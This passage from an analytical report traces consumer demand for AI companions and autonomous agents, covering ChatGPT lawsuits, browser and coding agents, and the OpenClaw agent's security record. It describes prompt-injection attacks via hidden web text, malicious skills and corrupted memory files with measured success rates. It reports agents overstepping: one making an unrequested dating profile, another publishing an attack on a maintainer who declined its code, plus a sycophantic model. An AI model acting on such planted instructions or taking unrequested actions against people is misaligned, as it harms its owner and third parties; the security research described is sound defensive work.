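The protesters had already influenced OpenAI's products, though. The company credits their feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. This was demand pull from a small, vocal group of mostly paying customers rather than from the average user, and it got a trait built into later versions for everyone.

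### A stable character without self-knowledge

Users of Replika and GPT-4o rewarded a consistent character, but this doesn't show that they wanted software that models itself accurately. A character is a self-description that the software keeps and uses, so it counts as self-modelling in the broad sense, but it can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a Replika could consistently call itself a user's wife even though the marriage was only a subscription setting.

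An accurate self-model would include what the system can do, what it has stored and how to change its settings. When Willison asked ChatGPT how to opt out of its new memory, it couldn't tell him, though it could describe his cooking habits in detail. One failed question proves little about chatbots in general, but it shows that a product can sell well without an accurate self-model.

Some users may prefer an inaccurate description of their companion. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people mourned most when they learned that their companion was talking to 8,000 others and was in love with 600 of them. The love was fictional, but a commercial chatbot does serve thousands of people at once. A companion that kept reminding users of this would probably be less popular, though more truthful.

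This weakens the claim that consumer demand is bringing self-modelling to market. Consumers have shown strong demand for one form of it, the written character, which later reappeared in the files that define an always-on agent's identity. The evidence from chatbots gives little sign that consumers look for accurate self-knowledge in a product, or would notice it.

A stable character can also make a chatbot safer. If a company has written down how its model should behave, testers can check each new version against that description and treat a change as a warning. OpenAI's expert testers did something like this in April 2025, when they sensed that the model's behaviour was off before any measurement showed it. The company then promised to consider blocking a release over personality or other behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. A model with a stable character should also be harder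 to push into agreeing with users' delusions, and stability spares people the kind of distress that followed Replika's change.

That argument works only if the character is good, since a companion that reliably flatters is also stable. Attachment also makes a bad character harder to withdraw. OpenAI said it had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance in GPT-5 compared with the model that people were fighting to keep. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. OpenAI meant this as a protection, but to some users it felt like another interruption by a stranger.

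### Age checks and lawsuits

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in early August 2025. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. It introduced parental controls in September, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

Legislators also began regulating companion chatbots. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires them to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. New York had introduced similar rules two months earlier.

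Also in January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, so it could apply stricter settings to those who seemed under 18. The company presented this partly as a step towards a version for adults with fewer restrictions. Age prediction therefore protects children but also helps OpenAI commercially, since the company can give adults what they ask for without giving it to children. Luka had failed to do roughly the same thing in 2023.

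Despite these measures, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety.

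The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict AI that improves itself until developers can show that it shares human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the complaints extend to hacking by AI agents. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), so OpenAI has reason to take them seriously.

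OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as conceding that no system can be perfect and asking for rules that cover the entire industry. The article adds that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August.

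No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update partly supports each side. OpenAI confirmed that users' approval helped make the model more agreeable, and that it released the model despite its testers' doubts. But it also described a mistake that it reversed within days, which differs from a plan to keep people hooked. The protections OpenAI lists are real, but their timing doesn't suggest that customers demanded them. Parental controls came a month after the Raine family sued, and ChatGPT for Teens came two months after Florida sued.

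## Browser and coding agents, 2024 to 2025

In early 2024, two start-ups tried to sell gadgets that would act for their owners. Rabbit promised that its R1, a $199 pocket device, would learn to use apps, and buyers ordered the first 10,000 within a day of the announcement in January. When the R1 reached them that spring, it worked with only four services, including Uber and Spotify, and reviewers found it unreliable even with those. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 badge with a $24 monthly subscription, did worse. The Verge reported that by the summer customers were returning more pins than they bought. HP bought most of Humane's assets in February 2025, and the pins stopped working ten days later.

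These failures are weak evidence against demand. People paid for autonomy because of a demonstration, but neither company had a model that could deliver it. Anthropic did not let developers try computer use, which allowed a version of its Claude model to operate an ordinary computer screen, until October 2024.

### The main releases

| Date | Product | Company | First customers |
|---|---|---|---|
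| October 2024 | Computer use | Anthropic | Developers, who paid by the amount they used |
| January 2025 | Operator (browser agent) | OpenAI | American subscribers paying $200 a month |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (coding agent) | Anthropic | Programmers, in a preview, with general release in May |
| April 2025 | Codex (coding agent) | OpenAI | Programmers |
| July 2025 | Comet (browser with an agent) | Perplexity | Subscribers paying $200 a month, and some people on a waiting list |
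| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Subscribers paying $20 a month or more |
| October 2025 | Atlas (browser with an agent) | OpenAI | Mac users, with the agent reserved for subscribers |

The first browser agents cost $200 a month, more than most households pay for software, so their early customers were unusual. The companies designed them for both home and office use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking the agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, or to prepare the user for client meetings. ChatGPT Agent absorbed Operator's main functions, and Perplexity made Comet free to everyone in October 2025.

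### How an agent works a screen

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to reorder the printer ink they bought last year. The agent repeats four steps until it finishes:

1. The software captures the current page, either as a screenshot or as a list of the text, links and buttons on it.
2. A language model reads this together with the request and a record of the steps so far, and picks one action, such as clicking "Your orders".
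3. Ordinary software performs the click.
4. The software captures the new page, and the model checks whether the click did what it should have. It then picks another action, changes its plan, or stops.

Programmers don't have to foresee the sequence, whereas they did for each of Alexa's intents. But errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it will finish with none left unrepaired 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰), so the check in step 4 matters a great deal.

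Coding agents run the same loop on files and commands, but they can check their work much more reliably. A program either passes its tests or fails them, while a browser agent that books a flight for the wrong day gets no such warning. Programmers also keep old versions they can restore. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's study of Codex, describes software as a field where an AI's work is comparatively easy to verify. These differences are a technical reason, separate from what buyers wanted, that useful autonomy arrived in coding first.

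Test scores for browser agents rose quickly. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that one system completed about 59 percent of the tasks in a standard set of website tests and a later one 89 percent, but adds that such scores reveal little about reliability in daily use. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try Operator and Manus, a similar agent, on the kinds of tasks that companies advertise. The participants were generally impressed, but they misjudged what the agents could do, and the agents were poor at monitoring their own work and its limits. Customers would not have asked for an accurate self-model by name, but it would have made these products easier to use.

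### Who paid for autonomy

Three large studies of usage cover parts of the market, and each leaves out something important.

| Study | Who it covers | Main findings | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, by OpenAI and academic economists | Consumer plans, up to July 2025 | Over 70% of messages had nothing to do with work | Demand for ChatGPT Agent, which launched that month |
| Comet, by Perplexity and a Harvard researcher | Desktop users, July to October 2025 | 55% of requests to the agent were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational | Business demand, because it excludes company accounts |
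| Claude, by Anthropic | Developers and companies that build on its models, late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly half of agents' actions were in software engineering | How many customers that represents, because a long coding job counts many times |

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that personal use of the chatbot grew even faster than use for work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49 percent of messages as asking for information or advice and 40 percent as "doing", which mostly means getting ChatGPT to draft or plan something. Gizmodo reported that only 4.2 percent concerned programming. Consumers had adopted a product that answers questions, and on an enormous scale, but this doesn't establish that they wanted one that acts.

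ChatGPT Agent was a more direct test. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the product, reports that it peaked at four million weekly users around its launch, about 11 percent of ChatGPT's paying users. Within a few months, fewer than one million paying subscribers were using it each week. OpenAI also halved its 2025 forecast for revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. The same person said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that browses the web. According to VentureBeat, subscribers on the $20 plan were also limited to 40 messages a month, but that cap doesn't explain why most of the early users stopped coming back.

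Comet's figures are more encouraging. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analyzed hundreds of millions of interactions and found that use of the agent grew steadily. They also classified every agent request from 100,000 randomly sampled users. Help with course exercises was the most common task, at 9 percent, and shopping for goods made up another 9 percent. Over time, people moved from travel and entertainment towards productivity, learning and job hunting. This is evidence that ordinary people found uses for a browser agent, but it doesn't show that they would have paid for one, because most of Comet's users joined after it became free.

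In the study, users who joined on the first day of access, mostly $200 subscribers, made nine times as many agent requests on average as those who joined in October. Much of this gap probably reflects longer access rather than stronger demand among people who did pay. The figures appear to be totals for the whole period, and the first group had 15 weeks to make requests while the last had less than three. If everyone had used the agent at the same rate, the first group would still have made about five times as many.

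Coding agents quickly found paying customers. Anthropic announced that by November 2025, six months after general release, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic later found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Codex had five million weekly users by the end of May 2026. That July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new product that produces spreadsheets, documents and presentations, together passed ten million. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) explains that OpenAI had spent the year trying to turn ChatGPT from a consumer habit into software that businesses pay for.

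Comparing Codex in 2026 with ChatGPT Agent in 2025 isn't entirely fair, because the models had improved in between. OpenAI's decisions about its own products are stronger evidence. In February 2026, it was still adjusting Atlas to suit users, and its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes announced that the agent was less "lazy" about tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. In July, OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the browsing features into a new desktop app and was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic.

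The evidence therefore suggests that work was the main source of paid demand for autonomy in this period, which only partly weakens the claim about consumers. Many programmers use coding agents on the same personal subscriptions that other people use to find recipes, and 30 percent of requests to Comet's agent were professional even without company accounts. These customers were choosing tools for their jobs, but they chose individually, so product iteration worked much as it does for consumer goods. Abilities developed for them then spread to other uses, and by July 2026 more than a million people were using Codex for work outside software.

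Little is known about how much people use agents to act in other settings. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that evidence is scarce on how common agents with tools for taking action are and how their environments limit them.

### Prompt injection

The loop that makes an agent useful also exposes it to prompt injection, because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long piece of text. Developers can label which part came from the user and train the model to treat everything else as information, but training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions that someone else has put in the page.

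If someone asks an agent to compare reviews of a kettle, one review might contain a sentence, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling AI agents to open the reader's email and pass on what they find. A person would miss or ignore the sentence, but an agent might follow it. A chatbot with no tools could at worst give a bad answer, but an agent in a browser where its user is logged in can reach the user's email, shopping accounts and perhaps bank account.

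In August 2025, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet give away its user's email address and a login code. Staufer and colleagues also record attacks in which a specially made link could extract data from services connected to Comet.

The companies knew about the risk when they launched. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for prompt injection and monitored it for attacks, but warned that the agent's wider reach still made its overall risk higher, according to Process Excellence Network's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent that performs complex, multistep tasks*. Anthropic was more cautious with its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, and opened the first test in August 2025 to only 1,000 subscribers. It disclosed that attacks in its own trials had succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent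 with them, which was a good reason to limit the test.

When Atlas launched two months later, Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent closely the whole time. OpenAI's head of security responded with more detail. But users gain little by delegating a task like buying ink if they have to watch the agent do it.

### Why confirmation steps cost convenience

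A confirmation step gives the user a chance to refuse a purchase or email prompted by a malicious instruction, but it doesn't prevent the agent from reading that instruction. It covers only the actions that the designers thought to include, and an agent can leak information just by opening a web address.

Every confirmation takes time, including the many that turn out to be unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the probability that the user notices, *L* the loss that refusing it would prevent, and *k* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

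*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $500. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, a ten-second confirmation request costs about 8 cents. Each request is worth 50 cents to a careful user who catches every harmful action, but only 7 cents to an inattentive user who catches 14 percent of them, which is slightly less than the interruption costs. If the agent asks only about actions with a one-in-50 chance of harm, each request is worth about $1.40 even to the inattentive user.

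The example leaves out waiting, which is the larger problem. People delegate a job so they can do something else. If an agent stops to ask a question two minutes after its user has gone to lunch, the job sits idle until the user returns an hour later.

### ChatGPT Agent and Comet

ChatGPT Agent and Comet came out within ten days of each other and handled this trade-off differently. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. It asks for approval before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* describes a Watch Mode that requires active supervision. The agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and its command line has limited network access. It was the only product in the index that signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check which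 agent is visiting.

Comet acts inside its user's own browser. Staufer and colleagues place it at autonomy levels L4 to L5 and found that, once given a request, it worked on its own and could not easily be steered until it finished. They found no safety evaluation specific to the agent and no outside testing, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection. They conclude that Comet combined the highest autonomy in the index with minimal disclosure about safety. This contrast may be somewhat too sharp, because they also count four browser agents that stop for high-risk steps such as payments, and the index has only five browser agents, so Comet may be one of the four.

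Comet and ChatGPT Agent were similar products with different levels of autonomy, but they differed in too many other ways to be a good test of what buyers prefer. Comet became free and replaced a browser that people used all day, while ChatGPT Agent was a feature with usage limits inside a chatbot. There is no good evidence that confirmation steps drove people away from ChatGPT Agent, or that their absence attracted people to Comet.

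### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The index by Staufer and colleagues is the broadest record of which protections companies had documented by the end of 2025. The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to meet four conditions on what it could do:

- work at L2 or above
- pursue a general goal through at least three actions of its own
- change things outside the conversation
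- handle varied tasks

An agent also had to be significant, meaning that it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, came from a company worth at least $1 billion, or came from a developer already prominent in AI safety or transparency schemes. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without engineering skills. This rule excluded tools that only write code, but Claude Code and Codex were included because people can use them for other things.

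The researchers looked up 45 facts about each agent, using only public information and corrections from the companies. They ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to respond, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
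| Enterprise | 13 | L3 to L5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which describe how the developer tested that agent for safety. Testing the underlying model isn't enough, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools, memory and permissions. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and found documented defences against prompt injection for only seven.

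Enterprise agents had the largest share of missing entries, and some also reached L5. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, can run without approval whenever a customer record changes, an ability that few households had before the always-on agents of 2026. Enterprise agents therefore don't fit the pattern suggested by chat and browser agents alone, in which consumers get more autonomy and less safety. If consumers' poor judgement of safety were the main cause of missing documentation, products for professional buyers should have been better documented.

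Companies that build enterprise agents may have done better in ways the index doesn't capture. They often leave the safeguards to the customer, who chooses which data an agent can reach and which actions need approval. Most of these products hold general security certificates, and a large customer can ask for test results privately. Breeze requires approval by default and works mainly on a company's internal databases, which limits the damage it can do. A lack of documentation doesn't prove that either Breeze or Comet lacks protections. The gap between 60 and 66 percent is also small, given that the browser figure is based on five products.

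The amount of public safety information seems to depend at least as much on who made the agent as on who bought it. Claude Code was the only agent with public information for all eight safety entries. Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot each had information for only one. Large AI developers generally documented the most, perhaps because they have safety staff and had already promised governments to report on their models, though they also have the most to lose from a scandal.

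### How approval habits change

People who haven't yet used an agent tend to want a cautious one. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a small study of agents that could choose a household's energy tariff, every participant initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it.

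By default, Claude Code asked for approval of each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had reached 750. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every step and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

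This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Frequent interruptions also don't show that these users caught the dangerous actions. When Anthropic looked at why people interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by Claude being slow or doing too much.

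The study also gives some evidence that demand for autonomy lagged behind what the models could do. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust or ambition played a part. Long turns then became slightly shorter as the number of users doubled, possibly because newcomers were more careful.

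Six months later, Anthropic published much less flattering figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, even more than Vista's owners had, though again the rate alone proves little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Still, the decline is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

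The form of the question also matters. When Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. People evidently use their judgement when there is something worth judging, which supports asking them rarely and about larger decisions.

By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. In August, Anthropic made a different safeguard, auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outsiders. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in an experiment. In October, Anthropic said it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

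Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, and an 11 percent miss rate is still considerable when an agent runs for hours. The company recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Still, users' impatience with one protection led to another that interrupts them less and appears to work better. The change came only after Claude Code had been on general sale for 15 months, during which its default protection depended on people reading requests that most of them were approving out of habit.

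## OpenClaw and users' choice of an always-on agent, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger spent a weekend connecting a language model to WhatsApp so he could control his computer by sending messages. He released the program as free, open-source software. He renamed it several times, once because of a trademark complaint from Anthropic, before calling it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It is an always-on agent, so it can work while its owner is away.

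No large company advertised OpenClaw or put it on people's phones. Users had to hear about it, install it themselves, and usually pay a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for model access. They chose persistence and autonomy more deliberately than someone whose smart speaker gains a feature in an update.

### How OpenClaw spread

The program attracted little attention for two months, until a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January. Within a few days the project had 2 million visitors, according to *Agents Unleashed*, and Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought them to run their agents around the clock. In the same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which brought OpenClaw more publicity.

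Programmers share code on GitHub, where users bookmark projects by giving them stars. OpenClaw had over 114,000 stars when it was two months old, which surprised Willison because it was awkward to set up. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 by 15 February. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335,000 by 24 March, after a surge of interest in China, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 for 26 August. People can star a project without installing it, so stars measure attention better than use.

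Security companies found installations by scanning the internet for OpenClaw's control page, which owners should keep private. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed pages rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, ending on 31 January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 separate installations from daily scans between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports over 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning, around 9 February.

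Later counts are much less consistent. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) cites a SecurityScorecard figure that had more than tripled by 12 February. For late March, Li and colleagues cite a figure of about 500,000, while a post on longform.social cites a Censys count of 63,070. Both late March figures are second-hand, and the eightfold gap between them is too large to explain by ordinary differences in method.

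None of these figures gives the number of users. The scans missed everyone who kept the control page private, as the instructions recommended, and counted some abandoned experiments. They also don't show how many agents attackers broke into, since most of the pages Censys found still required a token, a kind of password. The early scans do support the conclusion that tens of thousands of people were running OpenClaw within about two weeks of its becoming famous. Li and colleagues also report 3 million monthly users by April, but that number comes from secondary sources and nobody seems to have checked it.

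### Memory, identity and a scheduled wake-up

Most of what makes OpenClaw different from a chatbot is in a folder of text files. Suppose an owner asks it to watch for an email about a school trip:

1. The request arrives through a messaging app. The software combines it with the recent conversation and several files. SOUL.md describes the agent's character and values, IDENTITY.md gives its name, USER.md describes the owner, and MEMORY.md holds what the agent has learned.
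2. The model reads all this and picks an action, such as searching the inbox. It works in the same loop as a browser agent, but it can also run commands and change files on the owner's computer.
3. For unfamiliar jobs it can use skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with small programs attached. Owners can add more from ClawHub, a public directory.
4. The agent notes the date of the trip in MEMORY.md and adds the task to HEARTBEAT.md, its list of things to check.
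5. At regular intervals the software wakes the agent and has it go through the list. If the email has come, the agent messages the owner. If nothing needs attention, the owner normally sees nothing at all.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) that the wake-up takes place in the same session as the owner's conversation. This is convenient because the agent already knows what the owner cares about when it checks the inbox. It also means whatever the agent reads while the owner is asleep can affect its answers the next morning.

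The memory files and the wake-up make OpenClaw persistent. The identity files are a written self-description, much like the characters that Replika's users paid for. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a step after installation, known as "hatching", in which the agent asks its owner what to call itself and how to talk. Another file, TOOLS.md, lists the tools available to the agent. This list helps the agent complete tasks and is closer to the practical self-model of a robot vacuum. But a robot vacuum uses the walls to correct its estimate of its position, while nothing forces OpenClaw's files to be accurate, and the agent can rewrite them.

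OpenClaw can ask for approval before running commands, and owners can tell it to stop asking about a given type of command. Li and colleagues, citing Microsoft, report that most users do this, but don't give a percentage. An agent with those permissions that works through its list overnight is close to L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and unlike a robot vacuum, it can do many different things.

Some agents acted more independently than their owners expected. Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his agent had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. Willison describes an agent that offered code to a volunteer-run software project and, when the volunteer Scott Shambaugh turned it down, published a blog post attacking him.

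OpenClaw became popular only months after ChatGPT Agent had lost most of its users, so people apparently wanted a general-purpose agent in some form. OpenClaw remembered things, could contact its owner without being prompted, and worked inside apps people already had open all day. It also used newer models, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. Technology push clearly played a part, since one person could build the first version in a weekend only because companies had already built capable models.

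### Security failures and fixes

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, documented four security failures that became public within ten days (MITRE, 2026). Zhang and colleagues found another in the scheduled wake-up when they tested the 24 January version.

| Failure | Public by | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Owners could put the control page on the open internet without a password | 25 January | About five days later, the first version named OpenClaw required a password or token |
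| Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a harmful skill on ClawHub | 26 January | No single fix, and moderators were still removing skills in the spring |
| One click on a malicious link could give a stranger control of the agent | 1 February | The version of 29 January had already fixed it |
| A web page could leave lasting instructions in the agent | 3 February | MITRE lists general defences but no completed fix |
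| Material from the wake-up stayed in the owner's conversation | March | A partial fix, proposed on 16 February, 23 days after the version tested |

Simple repairs came within days, whereas Ecovacs had left a known flaw in its robot vacuums for months. But many owners didn't install the repairs. Techzine reported that most of the exposed installations were running versions older than the one that fixed the malicious-link flaw. Cruz found that people were still setting up new copies of the previous version after the name change, and that the new version accepted a single letter as a password. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering ChatGPT update for everyone in about a day, but Steinberger couldn't change the software on other people's computers.

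Harmful skills were harder to deal with. In February, Koi Security found 341 among the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, and the total later reached 1,184. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that after filtering became stricter, the team handled more than 700 moderation cases in a month, about 460 of them appeals by authors whose skills the filter had wrongly flagged.

Steinberger also counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. The team published 535 as advisories and rejected 746 as invalid, including many that reported only that the agent could run commands, which it was built to do. Steinberger has an interest in making the problems look small, but his figures are a reason not to treat every report as a flaw. Pirch and colleagues still count over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

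Ordinary users did little to speed up these protections, and some resisted them. According to GitHub, owners complained when the project tightened the limits on which files an agent could reach. Steinberger says some of the security work took features away from regular users, and that most of it dealt with threats they would never face, such as several people sharing one agent. The team did the work because companies had started to use OpenClaw. Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and OpenAI contributed staff, money or tools. In March, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks.

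The project's default settings still favour convenience. The Register found version 2.0, released in August 2026, much easier to install. But the sandbox, which keeps risky programs away from the rest of the computer, was still off by default.

### A measured conflict between memory and safety

An agent that writes its own notes can record something false and act on it for months. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that the same stored state that makes long jobs possible also makes errors last.

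This can happen without prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read posts on a copy of Moltbook during their wake-ups. The posts contained wrong information about software, finance and academic references, but no hidden commands. In the worst conditions, the misinformation affected 61 percent of the agents' later answers in the same session. Agents saved it to long-term memory up to 91 percent of the time, and it affected up to 76 percent of answers in a new session.

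*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., April 2026) measured how much harm corrupted files could do. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They used their own accounts, and no real money moved. In half of the 12 scenarios, the agent would leak something private, such as a passport scan. In the rest, it would do something hard to undo, such as refunding customers or deleting emails.

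The researchers tested four models in every scenario, first with clean files and then with corrupted memory, identity files or skills. They ran each test five times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking. The average success rate was 24.6 percent with clean files, 64.3 percent with corrupted identity files, 68.3 percent with corrupted skills and 74.4 percent with corrupted memory. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but the success rate against it still rose from 10 percent to between 33 and 55 percent.

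As a protection, Wang and colleagues then told the agent to be careful about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval before writing to them. They also gave it a matching set of legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details, to see how the protection affected them.

| Model | Harmful changes saved, no protection | Harmful changes saved, protected | Legitimate updates saved, protected |
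|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Without protection, every model saved all of the legitimate updates. The instruction therefore stopped about 94 percent of both the legitimate updates and the harmful changes that would otherwise have gone through. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a slightly larger share of the harmful changes than of the legitimate ones.

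Suppose 100 out of 10,000 proposed changes are harmful. At the average rates, an unprotected agent would save 9,900 legitimate changes and 87 harmful ones. A protected agent would save about 609 legitimate changes and 5 harmful ones. The harmful share of saved changes falls only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.8 percent. The owner is much safer only because the agent saves so few changes of any kind that it has almost stopped learning.

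OpenClaw therefore differs from the Ecovacs camera, where a proper PIN check would have taken away nothing that owners valued. In OpenClaw, attackers exploited the same ability that users wanted, and the models couldn't distinguish good changes from bad ones well enough to allow only the good ones. A developer who ships self-updating memory without this protection isn't necessarily careless, because the protection would remove most of the feature.

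The conflict may be less severe in ordinary use. The protection told the agent to wait for approval, and the experiment apparently counted updates that were still waiting as blocked, though a real owner could have approved them. But these requests would interrupt the owner, with the problems already seen in Vista and Claude Code, and the owner would have to spot false entries that the researchers had designed to look plausible. If the agent ran at three in the morning, nobody would be available to approve its updates.

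Wang and colleagues also sent the harmful changes to the agent directly as messages, so the results don't show how easily a stranger could get those changes to the agent. Steinberger says that OpenClaw is for one trusted person, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its powers. That is a fair answer to some of the attacks, but it doesn't help with false information in an email the agent reads for its owner.

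A safeguard that checks actions may be a better compromise than one that freezes memory. When Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a security checklist to go through before acting, the success rate of attacks using corrupted memory fell from 89.2 to 17.5 percent, and the agent could still take notes. Attacks using corrupted skills still succeeded 63.8 percent of the time, because a skill's program can run without the model reading it. Labelling each memory with its source might also help. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored its owner's commands and text from web pages in the same way, with no record of which to trust. The conflict was found in one design with the models of early 2026, and better engineering could reduce it.

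### Security-first variants

Anyone could copy OpenClaw's design, and within weeks there were dozens of alternatives. Two of them put security first. NanoClaw runs agents in containers, which are sealed-off areas of the computer. IronClaw encrypts stored data, limits what tools can reach and tries to block prompt injection. Both were free and offered a similar kind of agent with stronger protection.

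If stars are any guide, far fewer people chose them. Li and colleagues give these figures for late April 2026:

| Agent | Started | Main attraction | Stars | Copies made by other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | Many features | Over 360,000 | Not given |
| Nanobot | 1 February 2026 | Short, simple code | 37,400 | 6,500 |
| ZeroClaw | 13 February 2026 | Efficiency | 30,600 | 4,500 |
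| PicoClaw | 4 February 2026 | Runs on small devices | 28,500 | 4,100 |
| NanoClaw | 31 January 2026 | Isolation, short code | 28,000 | 12,600 |

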